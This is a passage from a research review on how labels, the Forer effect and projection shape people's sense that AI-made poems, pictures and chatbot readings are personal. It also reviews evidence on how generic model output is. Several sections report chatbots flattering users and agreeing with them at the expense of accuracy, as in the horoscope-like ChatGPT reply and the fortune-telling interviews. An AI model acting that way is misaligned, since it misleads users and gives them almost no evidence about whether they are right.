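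The label effect is the change in how people rate a work when they are told who or what made it. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, people who thought ten poems were by human poets rated them 0.81 points higher than people who thought the same poems were by an AI program. The first group also saw the names of well-known poets, so part of the difference may come from the poets' fame.

Similar results exist for pictures. *Humans versus AI* (2023) describes an experiment by Chiarella and colleagues with two abstract paintings, both made by humans. The researchers randomly labeled one as made by a human and the other by AI, and people tended to prefer whichever had the human label. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (2022), people reported more emotion on average when they thought an artist was human (4.09 compared with 3.17). The difference was about a third of a standard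 deviation, so the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal.

People judge creative writing more harshly when they believe it came from AI. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes this bias as very hard to overcome. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 556 people and 13 AI models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4. Both the people and the models were biased toward passages labeled as human-written.

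Being told who made something seems to matter more for art than for personality sketches, which people rated about the same whether they thought a psychologist or a computer had written them. This is probably because a description can be accurate whoever wrote it, while people value art partly for the effort and experience behind it. *Humans versus AI* reports that people became less biased against computer-made art after watching videos of robots physically making it, perhaps because they could see something like effort.

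A "by AI" label also differs from the "for you" label on a personality sketch because it identifies where a work came from rather than whom it is about. The woman who connects a haiku with her late mother might like it less after learning that a language model wrote it, but its lines would fit her memories just as well.

### Why people think a human made their favorite

Most pictures and poems online have no reliable label, so people often have to guess who made them. Chen and colleagues examined how these guesses relate to what people like. They used answers from an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024, in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures. Humans had made 24 of them and AI the other 26. The typical person got 60% right. At the end, people named their favorite picture, and 9,152 of them had also judged who made that picture.

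People thought a human had made their favorite 76.6% of the time. Others judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. To compare people and pictures fairly, Chen and colleagues used the model

H = βF + a + g + e

where H is 1 if a person judged a picture human-made and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if that picture was the person's favorite. The term a allows for how often that person answered "human" in general, g allows for how human the picture looked to everyone, and e is whatever remains. The estimate of β was 0.221. People were therefore 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favorite.

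The figure was almost the same for favorites made by AI (21.8 points) and by humans (22.4). It was positive for all 50 pictures, including those that most people identified correctly. For example, 22% of the people who liked an AI picture called *Ancient Gate* best mistook it for human work, compared with only 9% of other people.

Chen and colleagues checked several simple explanations for the link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it. The link was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before, so recognizing famous paintings didn't explain it. Some people might like old paintings and call every picture in that style human-made, but the link was still about 20 points when each favorite was compared with similar-looking pictures. Among people who said they mainly looked for errors, such as badly drawn hands, the link was 23.4 points.

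Liking a picture was poor evidence that a human had made it. AI pictures made up 55.6% of the favorites and 52.2% of the other pictures that the same people judged. The odds that a picture was human-made were about 0.87 times as high for favorites as for the others, so being someone's favorite was very slight evidence of AI. Yet the odds that people called a picture human-made were nearly four times as high when it was their favorite.

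The test was clearly limited, because its participants were readers of one blog who chose to take part, and the organizer had screened out AI pictures with obvious defects. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Porter and Machery's poetry data, where people rated each poem before guessing whether a human or a machine wrote it. Each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the chance of a "human" answer by 11.5 percentage points, and this increase was almost the same for human and machine-made poems.

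People's opinions of AI art made some difference. The last column of this table gives β within each group, in percentage points.

| Opinion of AI art | Favorite was AI-made | Thought their AI-made favorite was human-made | Link between liking and a "human" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 24.8 |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 24.7 |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 22.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 21.0 |
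| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 16.6 |

Nearly half of the people who most disliked AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favorite, and four-fifths of those people thought a human had made it. This was partly because they chose AI pictures that looked human-made to everyone. But they were also about 9 percentage points more likely than the people who most liked AI art to answer "human" for the same picture.

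Chen and colleagues consider four possible explanations for the link. One is that people enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it. This would be the label effect, with people supplying the label themselves. In the poetry data, people rated poems they thought were human 0.89 points higher than those they thought were AI-written, close to the 0.81 points that an actual label produced. The link was also strongest among people who disliked AI art, as this explanation predicts.

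Another explanation is that people like a picture first and then take their enjoyment as evidence that a human made it. Chen and colleagues call this the beauty-is-human inference, and Porter and Machery had suggested the same about poems. It would explain why the link remained fairly strong among people who liked AI art. Some people also gave this kind of reason themselves. When their explanations mentioned things like beauty, soul or emotion, they answered "human" 80% of the time for pictures and 90% for poems. But such words appeared in only 1.7% of the explanations for pictures and 8.5% of those for poems.

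If this second explanation is right, people are making much the same mistake as Forer's students, who took a sketch that fit them as proof that the test worked. Both groups treat their own reaction as evidence of where something came from, although they would probably have reacted the same way whatever its source.

People may also notice something in a picture, such as a sense of purpose, that makes them both like it and think a human made it. Straffon and colleagues found that people preferred paintings that seemed more intentional, and Demmer's participants saw intentions even in random grids. Or people may simply want their answers to be consistent. They may feel more comfortable choosing a picture as a favorite after calling it human-made, or be reluctant to say that a machine wrote a poem they have praised.

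The data can't separate these explanations because nobody changed people's enjoyment or their beliefs while keeping the picture the same. In the picture test, people chose their favorites after making all their guesses, so they could have chosen from the pictures they already thought were human-made. In the poetry experiment, people rated the poems first, but they may have begun guessing whether a human or a machine wrote each one at the opening line. An earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues randomly varied which question came first, and the order made no difference. That doesn't help much, since people could have formed both opinions before answering, and a wish to be consistent would influence their second answer whichever question came first.

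Chen and colleagues propose an experiment based on research on mood. People in a good mood say they are more satisfied with their lives, but this effect is weaker if someone points out what caused the mood. Researchers could show people a picture while pleasant music plays, and remind only some of them that the music may be affecting how they feel. If people use their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it. If their belief about the maker produces the enjoyment, the reminder should make little difference. The test would work only if the reminder didn't change how closely people looked at the picture or what they believed about its maker.

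## Generic output from language models, and chatbots as fortune-tellers

People who explain machine art by the Forer effect usually assume that the machine's output is generic. "Generic" could mean that a model produces much the same thing every time, or that its output would suit almost any reader. Researchers have mostly measured repetition, and a text can be repetitive without suiting many people. For example, some language models keep writing stories about a lighthouse and someone called Elias, details that match few readers' lives.

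### How training narrows a model's output

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If "river" follows a certain opening more often than "escalator" does, the model gives "river" a higher probability. When the model writes, a program picks each word at random according to these probabilities, so common patterns come up often and rare ones occasionally.

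Developers then train the model on example answers and usually on human ratings. Raters compare answers to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This narrows the output if raters like familiar wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which raters tended to favor answers the model was already likely to give before this training, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Averaging more ratings doesn't remove a preference that raters share.

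A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose several images for a poem about loss are equally good, and raters' liking for the familiar adds α·log(p) to the score of an image with original probability p. If the training works perfectly, each image's new probability is proportional to

p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

and β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its original probabilities. With γ = 3, a number chosen only for illustration, the probabilities change like this:

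| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 64% |
| Shadow | 30% | 27% |
| Echo | 20% | 8% |
| Suitcase | 10% | 1% |

The model can still write about a suitcase, but it now does so once in a hundred poems instead of once in ten.

Some evidence links the narrowing to later stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that training on example answers preserved variety, while training on preferences reduced it. It also says that Hamilton and Mimno traced the Elias and lighthouse stories to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data, so a single batch of text can create a recurring pattern. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a comparison in which models without the later training did better at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. But narrowing isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes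 Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on examples left some models more varied than the text they were supposed to match.

### A million poems

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected over 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The requests covered 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. When asked for a haiku about incarceration, models from two companies began with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine."

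Haiku were the most alike of all the forms. Matthews and Hamilton compared pairs of poems by the same model on the same subject, dividing the number of content words the two shared by the number that appeared in either. Haiku averaged 0.159, which is the score two haiku with ten distinct content words each would get if they shared nearly three.

Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one used it in 65%. The Ministral models began about one poem in six with "in twilight's hush." When models added unrequested titles, they called 1,219 poems "The Weight of Light" and 1,042 "The Weight of What Was."

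Matthews and Hamilton also compared the models with published human poems. They counted a word once for each poem it appeared in, then worked out how much of the total came from the most common 1% of words. They did the same for rhyming pairs.

| Share of the total from | Models | Human poems |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest 1% of words | 46–62% | 25% |
| The commonest 1% of rhyming pairs | 31–50% | 12% |

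The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. There were about 70,000 poems from each model but only 1,442 by humans, and a larger collection contains more rare words. The most common 1% of words is 500 words in a collection with 50,000 different words, but only 100 in a collection with 10,000. Those 500 words will usually make up a larger share of the text, even if the writing is no more repetitive. Comparing 1,442 poems from each model with the human ones would be fairer. Published poets are also likely to be more inventive than most people who write poems.

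The models often use words like "heart," "world" and "quiet," which could suit a poem about almost anyone's life. This is some evidence that machine poems are general as well as repetitive. But nobody asked readers whether the poems applied to them, so the study has no equivalent of an acceptance rate.

### Stock pictures and popular choices

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a model that describes pictures. The generator made a picture from a text, the other model described it, and the generator made a new picture from the description. They ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, using 100 varied starting texts and seven levels of randomness in the descriptions. One loop began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved on to people reading in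 a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music." More randomness made the descriptions change more between rounds, but the loops still ended with the same kinds of picture.

Finding 12 groups is less striking than it seems, because the researchers' method will sort any collection into groups, and some of theirs are broad, such as domestic scenes and food. The study also included no loops in which people drew or described the pictures, though the researchers point out that stories drift toward the familiar when people retell them from memory.

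A loop also magnifies small losses. If an unusual detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 rounds. Someone who asks for a single picture would usually get the detail. The loops show which way the models drift, but they make ordinary pictures seem more generic than they are.

In a press release on Scimex, Hintze attributes much of the drift to the training pictures, which reflect what people like to photograph. The choice of model used to write the descriptions explained 13.6% of the variation in how much they changed between rounds, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%.

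Models also tend to pick popular options when they choose for people, although information about the person can reduce this tendency. For each of 1,000 Americans, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, gave GPT-4o pairs of Facebook pages that the person already followed and asked which one they should follow next. A generic agent, which had no information about the user, chose pages that were more popular than random picks from the same pairs by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A personalized agent had the user's age, gender, some of their other pages and a summary of their status updates. Its choices were closer in popularity to the random picks but still slightly more popular.

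In the second study, 348 people chose movies, books and podcasts from lists of 150. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations more popular than people's own. But a personalized agent, which had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, made choices that were about 0.7 standard deviations less popular than the person's own. Its choices were spread about as evenly across genres as the person's, but the items were slightly more alike when compared using numerical representations of them.

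Less popular choices didn't necessarily reflect the person better. With most kinds of personalization, agents were no more likely to make unusual choices for people whose own choices had been unusual than for anyone else. The exception was when the agent was given the person's earlier choices in the same category, especially if it picked everything at once.

### Getting more varied output

The simplest way to get more variety from a model is to make its word choices more random. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that this did little to make the writing seem more novel to readers and did more to make it incoherent.

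Another method, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, then pick one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for getting less typical answers without retraining the model. But in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did about as well as asking for all the possible answers, or slightly worse.

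Unusual requests may produce less generic poems. Matthews and Hamilton found that poems written in response to rare or unusual requests were almost as varied as human ones. The models had a large enough vocabulary for this, since even the one with the fewest different rhyming words used nearly 3,800. Someone who asks for "a deep poem" is therefore likely to get a more typical result than someone who asks for a poem about a particular suitcase on a particular platform.

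Researchers can also change the model itself. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) used a test of divergent thinking in which models name words that are as unrelated as possible. On average, 25.5% of the words came from each model's ten most common answers, and "galaxy," "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families. Adjusting the models' internal weights cut that share by about 10 percentage points.

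Larger models aren't always more varied. In the poetry study, OLMo models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters had nearly the same similarity scores, and both did better than every other model. The poems came from open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, and the picture loops also used open models. Neither study covers the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may be either more or less repetitive.

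### Fortune-telling with chatbots

*Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, by Xueer Lin and colleagues, describes how people use chatbots for readings about themselves, based on 1,045 posts from the social media platforms RedNote and Weibo. People typically gave the chatbot their birth details and asked it to act as a master of a traditional system such as Bazi, which reads a person's fate from their time of birth. They asked most often about love (27% of posts) and work (23%).

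One person thanked the chatbot DeepSeek for helping to find a ring. DeepSeek had said the ring was near water, and the owner supplied the exact location, the kitchen sink. The prediction was less specific than it sounds, because a typical home has several places with water and people often take off rings to wash their hands.

Some of the 20 people Lin and colleagues interviewed found a specific personal meaning in general advice. One took "pay attention to your kidneys" to mean not staying up so late. Seven found the readings vague, so people can notice generality without a researcher pointing it out.

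The posts show what people ask and how they talk about the answers, but not how often the readings are right. People may be more likely to post about a reading that happened to be right than one that was wrong. Even so, more posts expressed skepticism (36%) than strong trust (28%). Many of the skeptics wondered whether the chatbot was just telling people what they wanted to hear.

The interviews give a better idea of people's reasoning, but 20 volunteers can't show how common that reasoning is. Lin and colleagues used the Forer effect to explain what people said, along with people's tendency to favor information that fits their beliefs or wishes, but they didn't measure the effect. To test it, they would have needed to give some people a reading made for someone else.

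### Favorable predictions feel more personal

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) reports a randomized experiment in which 238 people gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played a simulated investment game. They then received three predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from astrology, their personality test and an AI system. Lee's team had written the predictions in advance, with some variations from ChatGPT, and ignored everyone's answers.

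Half of the people read that they made rational decisions and would get above-average returns, while the rest read that they were impulsive and would get below-average returns. Everyone rated each prediction on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below combine all three supposed sources.

| Rating | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalized | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 |
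| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 |

The two versions differed most in how personalized their predictions seemed, although both were equally impersonal. This fits Danis's finding that students thought a flattering sketch described them much better than an unflattering one. It also shows that flattery can affect how relevant a description feels to people, as well as how accurate they rate it.

Because Lee assigned people at random, the content of the predictions must have caused the difference. But the favorable version may also have been true of more people, and unlike Snyder and Shenkel, Lee had no separate group to check this. The predictions also weren't especially vague. "Impulsive" and "rational" are opposing claims, so the experiment is better evidence about flattery than about statements that fit everyone.

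People rated the AI predictions as more valid than the astrological ones, by about two-thirds of a point, and about as valid as the ones from the personality test. Lee also found that people who believed the AI predictions tended to believe the other two. Lee connects this with "rational superstition," the idea that people trust AI for reasons that have little to do with evidence. A simpler explanation is that all three predictions had almost the same content after different opening sentences, so someone who thought of herself as a rational investor had good reason to agree with all of them.

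The experiment tested how people react to a fixed text that they think came from an AI system. No participant talked to a chatbot or received a prediction that was really about them, so the results don't show whether people can tell a generic reply from a tailored one, or what happens when a chatbot responds to what they say.

### Are chatbots like cold readers?

In *The LLMentalist Effect*, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) argues that chatbots seem intelligent for the same reason psychics seem to read minds. He got the idea from Eden's post about Forer statements in chatbot replies. He thinks enthusiasts are the most likely to keep using chatbots, and that publicity leads them to expect intelligence. They ask questions, get replies that sound specific but are "statistically generic," and interpret them so that they fit. Bjarnason thinks the industry created this illusion by accident.

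In *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, the critic Gary Marcus called the comparison "damning and correct." A post on Freethought Blogs' *A psychic’s con* (2025) objected that the essay steers readers toward skepticism from the start, for instance by saying that real intelligence in chatbots would be "completely unexplained."

The comparison between chatbots and fortune-tellers works best for conversations about the user. Hyman said that in cold reading, the client supplies details and then credits the reader with them. A chatbot user can easily do the same, since a long conversation gives the chatbot many details to repeat.

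The comparison to fortune-tellers works much less well as a general account of chatbots, because a probable reply doesn't have to be vague. The most probable answer to "What is 17 times 23?" is 391, which is specific and correct. Someone who asks for a computer program can run it to see whether it works, and wishful interpretation won't fix it if it doesn't.

Bjarnason also suggests that human ratings train chatbots to produce Forer statements, because raters reward a confident tone and have little time to check facts. This is plausible, and somewhat more so because raters prefer familiar text. But text can be familiar without applying to everyone, and he doesn't count Forer statements in chatbot replies. Researchers could test his suggestion by collecting replies from a model before and after it was trained on ratings, then asking people who hadn't written the questions how many of the statements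 applied to them.

### Agreement, vagueness and insight

A printed horoscope is the same for everyone with the same star sign, but a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has typed. If a man tells a chatbot that he is afraid of losing his job at a bakery, the reply can mention the bakery. He may find the reply relevant because it is about his situation, though he may also project his own meaning onto it.

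A tailored reply can still be worthless as evidence. Suppose a woman writes that her sister stopped calling in March because the woman forgot her sister's birthday in May. A vague reply might say that families often find it hard to talk about what hurts them, which would suit almost anyone. An agreeing reply might say that forgetting the birthday clearly hurt her sister. That is specific to her, but it only repeats her own explanation. If she had blamed an unpaid loan, an agreeing chatbot would have blamed the loan. An insightful reply would use the dates she gave to point out something she had missed, that her sister stopped calling two months before the birthday.

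A chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that a user is right if it agrees almost as often with users who are wrong. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 95% of users who are right and 90% of users who are wrong. Its agreement is then only about 1.06 times as likely when a user is right (0.95/0.90), a figure called the likelihood ratio. If a friend agrees with 90% of people who are right and 30% of those who are wrong, the ratio is 3, so the friend's agreement is much better evidence. A reply can therefore depend heavily on the user's words and still provide almost no evidence about whether the user is right.

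Lee cites research showing that training on human ratings can encourage models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 20 people noticed that the chatbot often adapted its answers to their tone and expectations. Two expected or welcomed this because it gave them confidence, while two others said they would find a neutral tone more credible. One person who was thinking of resigning, but worried about it, stayed after the chatbot advised against quitting in 2025. The advice matched the person's worries, but we can't tell from an interview whether the chatbot was responding to them or gave cautious advice by chance.

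A chatbot's reply can mix real information about a user with vague praise. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, tried a popular prompt that asks ChatGPT to tell users something they may not know about themselves. ChatGPT had only a few stored notes about him, including that he was a Python programmer and had several open-source projects. Its reply mentioned two of the projects and praised him for "blending efficiency with creativity," a compliment that would suit almost any programmer who had released a useful tool.

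Willison saw this by comparing the reply with the stored notes, and he recommends that others read theirs before trying the prompt. He thinks someone who has told a chatbot more about their personal life may get a better-grounded reply. He also thinks even a horoscope can help people reflect on themselves.

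## How to tell projected relevance from real tailoring

Willison could check ChatGPT's description of him against its stored notes, but a reader who feels that a poem speaks to her usually has no such record. She may not know what the writer knew about her, and she can't tell from her own reaction, because a general line that she has matched to a memory can feel as personal as a line written about that memory.

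Collecting more people's reactions to a work doesn't show whether it was tailored to them. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026), 31 people aged 61 to 82 read four short stories by a language model about changing a health habit. Two stories were the same for everyone, and the model wrote the other two around each reader's own goals and difficulties. The researchers didn't tell the readers about the personalization. On a scale from 1 to 7, the personalized stories averaged 6.65 and 6.26 for relevance, and the fixed ones 5.77 and 5.97. Someone who saw only the fixed stories' ratings might have thought that those stories were personalized too.

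The personalized stories scored 0.58 points higher on average, but tailoring may not explain the whole gap. Both fixed stories were about eating habits, while a personalized one could be about walking or cycling. The model also wrote the personalized stories in three stages, choosing a coping strategy along the way, so they may simply have been better stories. The researchers could have separated these effects from tailoring by giving each person a story that the model had personalized for somebody else.

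### Swapping the items

That comparison is called a mismatched control. People also rate an item made for someone else, without knowing it. The stranger's story comes from the same procedure and has as much detail, but draws on another person's life. Giving every story to both the person it was made for and a stranger also cancels out differences in quality. If people find the stranger's stories much less relevant, the information about the reader mattered. If the ratings barely change, most of the felt relevance came from something else.

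This control is unnecessary for Bicking's haiku, but it is useful when the maker had information about the reader, as with a song based on someone's diary or a reply from a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

A fuller experiment also varies what people believe about the item. Some hear that it was made for them and others that it was made for someone else, whichever is true, because the "for you" label has an effect of its own, and not only on personality sketches. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial that found this effect with a sham treatment, which involved no real tailoring.

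When the experiment uses poems, it also needs an unrelated text, such as a poem about how a canal lock works, to show how people answer when almost nothing fits them.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| People's own poems and strangers' poems score about equally, far above the unrelated text | Readers find the relevance in general wording, and tailoring adds little |
| Own poems score high and strangers' poems score close to the unrelated text | The relevance depends on real information about the reader |
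| The "for you" label raises both kinds of poem equally | Believing that a poem is personal makes it feel more relevant, whoever it was made for |
| The label raises only own poems | The label may make people look for a connection, which they find only when the details are right |
| The label raises only strangers' poems | Correct details are convincing without a label, and the label makes up for their absence |
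| Strangers' poems score below the unrelated text | Wrong details put readers off |

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people rate how much a poem speaks to their own life, from 1 to 7.

| | Told it was written for them | Told it was written for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Written for them | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Written for a stranger | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Unrelated text | 2.0 | 2.0 |

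The share of felt relevance that survives the swap is the stranger's score divided by the person's own, after subtracting the score of the unrelated text from both. For people who think the poem is theirs, it is

(4.6 − 2.0) / (5.2 − 2.0) = 2.6 / 3.2 ≈ 81%

About four-fifths of the relevance people feel above the 2.0 baseline for unrelated text doesn't depend on any information about them. A stranger's poem with an honest label scores 1.8 points above that baseline, which must come from what the reader makes of fairly general lines. The "for you" label adds 0.8 points to either poem, and tailoring adds 0.6 points under either label. Together with the baseline, these add up to the top score of 5.2.

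The 81% depends heavily on the floor. If the unrelated text had scored 3.5, the same two poems would give 1.1/1.7, or 65%. A stock poem about loss would be a bad floor because people can project a good deal onto it, and subtracting its score would remove the projected relevance the experiment is meant to measure.

How much better a poem fits its intended reader than a stranger also depends on who the stranger is. If two women have both just lost their mothers, a poem written for one is nearly tailored to the other. Choosing strangers at random shows how well the poem fits a typical member of the group. Choosing people who are as different as possible makes tailoring look more important than it would with random pairs.

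Too many ratings at the top of the scale cause the opposite error, hiding real tailoring. In Quan and colleagues' study, 52% of the relevance ratings were 7s, and a reader who has already given a stranger's story a 7 can't rate the one tailored to her any higher.

### Personality profiles and horoscopes

Researchers have used mismatched controls to test personality descriptions for decades, often by asking people to pick out their own. In *Science versus the stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) gave 52 college students a standard personality questionnaire, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, and collected their date, time and place of birth. The students returned three weeks later and read four summaries, according to *Psychology vs Astrology* (Neuroskeptic, 2012). Two were their own, one based on the questionnaire and one on their astrological chart. The other two were the same kinds of summary for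 a randomly chosen fellow student.

In *Why Are Millennials Turning to Astrology?*, Vyse says that 79% of the students picked their real personality profile over the stranger's, but only 46% picked their real horoscope. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. If everyone either recognized their profile or guessed, 58% must have recognized it, since half of the remaining 42% would guess correctly. With 52 students, the 46% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a few students may have recognized their horoscopes, but most clearly didn't.

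The students also said which of the four summaries fitted them best. Neuroskeptic reports that 55% chose the personality profile based on their own answers, 35% chose one of the horoscopes and 10% chose the stranger's profile.

Wyman and Vyse also found a Forer effect in the accuracy ratings of both kinds of summary. Along with the choices, this suggests that people can find a stranger's profile fairly accurate and still tell that their own fits better. Ratings alone would not have shown the difference between the profile, which contained real information, and the horoscope, which apparently contained none. But people's choices don't show how relevant they found the text they rejected, so a good experiment would ask for both ratings and a choice.

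Robert Currey, who defends astrology, objects in a critique also titled *Science versus the Stars* that the students could easily recognize the personality profile because it repeated what they had said about themselves. It also had only five dimensions, while the horoscope had 29 separate statements to weigh. Both points are reasonable, and they make the 79% less impressive as a test of psychology. They do little to support the horoscopes, since the students still gave no sign of recognizing theirs, but they show that the comparison item should be about as hard to judge as the item being tested.

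In *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, Carlson (1983) asked people to find their own horoscope among three written by astrologers. The 83 people in the test group succeeded 34% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would give. But when 56 of them tried to find their own results from a personality test, they succeeded only 45% of the time, which wasn't far enough above a third to rule out luck. They may therefore have failed to pick their horoscopes because they couldn't recognize descriptions of themselves, even accurate ones.

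Carlson therefore drew no conclusion about astrology from this part of his experiment. If people can't recognize an accurate description of themselves, their failure to recognize their horoscope doesn't show that the horoscope is wrong. The personality results may have been hard to read, since they were graphs of 18 scores. An experiment on poems would have the same problem if people failed to pick out their own poem, so it should include at least one item with details so specific that nearly everyone recognizes it as their own.

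Carlson also had a control group of 94 people, who each saw the same three horoscopes as someone in the test group, none of them their own. They picked the test person's horoscope 45% of the time, more often than the test group did, which Carlson attributed to chance. A control group like this is still useful because some texts may appeal to everybody, and people who are guessing wouldn't then pick each text equally often.

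### Pictures built from people's lives

In the closest experiment on art, reported in *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* (2023), Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues asked people about important places, memories, interests and tastes. They found online photographs that matched the answers, then used a neural network to give each photograph the style of an existing artwork. For one participant who had written about a memorable vacation in Helsinki, they made a picture of a Helsinki landmark.

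One study paired participants whose answers were clearly different. Each person saw 20 pictures based on their own answers, 20 based on their partner's, 20 generic synthetic pictures and 20 real artworks. Within a pair, the two sets of personal pictures used the same styles. The participants didn't know that a computer had made some of the pictures or that some were about them. The analysis covered 40 people.

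The researchers mainly studied how appealing the pictures were, but they also asked how self-relevant each one was, to check that the method had worked. The table shows how far each kind of picture scored above or below the generic ones on a 0-to-1 scale, calculated from the differences they report.

| Pictures | Self-relevance | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| From the viewer's own life | +0.25 | +0.06 |
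| From the partner's life | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Real artworks | −0.03 | +0.05 |

If the generic pictures are the baseline, about 25% of the felt relevance remained after the swap (0.064/0.254). Vessel and colleagues suggest this is because the participants, all German speakers living in Europe, shared some experiences. The true share may be higher, since people could have found some personal connection in the generic pictures too.

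People liked pictures from their own life about as much as real art, but they liked pictures from a stranger's life no more than generic ones. Appeal is a poor measure of felt relevance, though. The real artworks were more appealing than the generic pictures but slightly less self-relevant, so measuring only appeal would have led to the wrong ranking for self-relevance.

Pictures based on specific memories scored 0.10 higher for appeal than the generic ones. Pictures based on common activities scored no higher, but there were only 39 of these. Familiarity explained little of the link between relevance and appeal.

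This is good evidence that real information about a person can make a picture feel more relevant, even if nobody points it out. It is weaker evidence about stock poems. A landmark in Helsinki is a concrete detail that matters to few people, and the researchers chose partners with different answers. Both make a picture less likely to feel relevant after it is swapped.

In Vessel and colleagues' earlier experiment with 148 museum works, shared opinion accounted for only 18% of the consistent variation in people's ratings of how relevant the works were to them. This also counts against a simple version of the Forer explanation, because people should have agreed more if pictures felt relevant by suiting almost everyone. Different people seem to have found a match in different works, even though the painters knew nothing about them and couldn't have tailored the works to them.

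### When the details are wrong

A message tailored to someone else can do worse than a generic one. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested this in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* with two experiments, on 658 and 642 people in the United States. Each person read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, and others addressed a group defined by age, gender, politics and religion. Mismatched posts were written for a contrasting profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman. The readers didn't know that posts had been targeted or mismatched.

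In the first experiment, the mismatched posts raised less money, and posts for the reader's own group raised no more than generic ones. In the second, posts for the reader's own group received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Wrong details therefore no longer reduced donations, but they still made the machine-written posts less persuasive to readers. These are the ratings from the second experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

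| Post written for | By a language model | By a person |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own group | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| Nobody in particular | 4.94 | 4.40 |
| A contrasting group | 4.55 | 4.44 |

The model's generic posts were as persuasive as its tailored ones, which fits the Forer explanation. The lower score for mismatched posts also fits, because a Barnum statement works partly by leaving out details that could be wrong. The differences between the human-written posts were too small to be significant, perhaps because people tailored their posts less heavily than the model did. But both experiments measured persuasion, and someone can find an appeal convincing without feeling that it is about them. Using contrasting profiles also makes this a harsher test than using a random stranger's profile would.

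Adding correct information about a person doesn't always make a message seem more relevant to them, either. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week. For each moment, a language model could write up to eight messages encouraging exercise, half of them with access to the person's personality scores. The scores made no detectable difference to how relevant, fitting or generic people found a single message. But every message already drew on details such as the person's mood, location and plans, and none were written for someone else, so the study tested only the effect of adding personality scores to messages that were already tailored.

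People who received a larger share of personality-based messages rated their messages as more personalized overall. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the effect may build up over time. This is weak evidence, because the shares ranged only from 40% to 57% and resulted from the model's selection of messages, not random assignment. Participants also rated messages about situations they remembered, instead of receiving them in daily life.

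In a mismatched control, it is better to have each person rate both poems made for them and poems made for strangers. For nearly all the ratings in the study, more than half of the variation was between people, not between the messages that one person read. Some people readily call a message personal and others rarely do. If one group rates poems made for them and another group rates poems made for strangers, a few generous raters could hide the effect of tailoring.

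### The missing experiment on poems and songs

These results support the Forer explanation for texts that contain little real information about the reader, such as the horoscopes, but not for everything that feels personal. People usually recognized their own personality profiles and found pictures from their own lives more relevant than pictures from someone else's. A machine-made poem could fall anywhere between the horoscope and the picture of Helsinki, depending on what information the model had about the reader and how much of it ended up in the poem.

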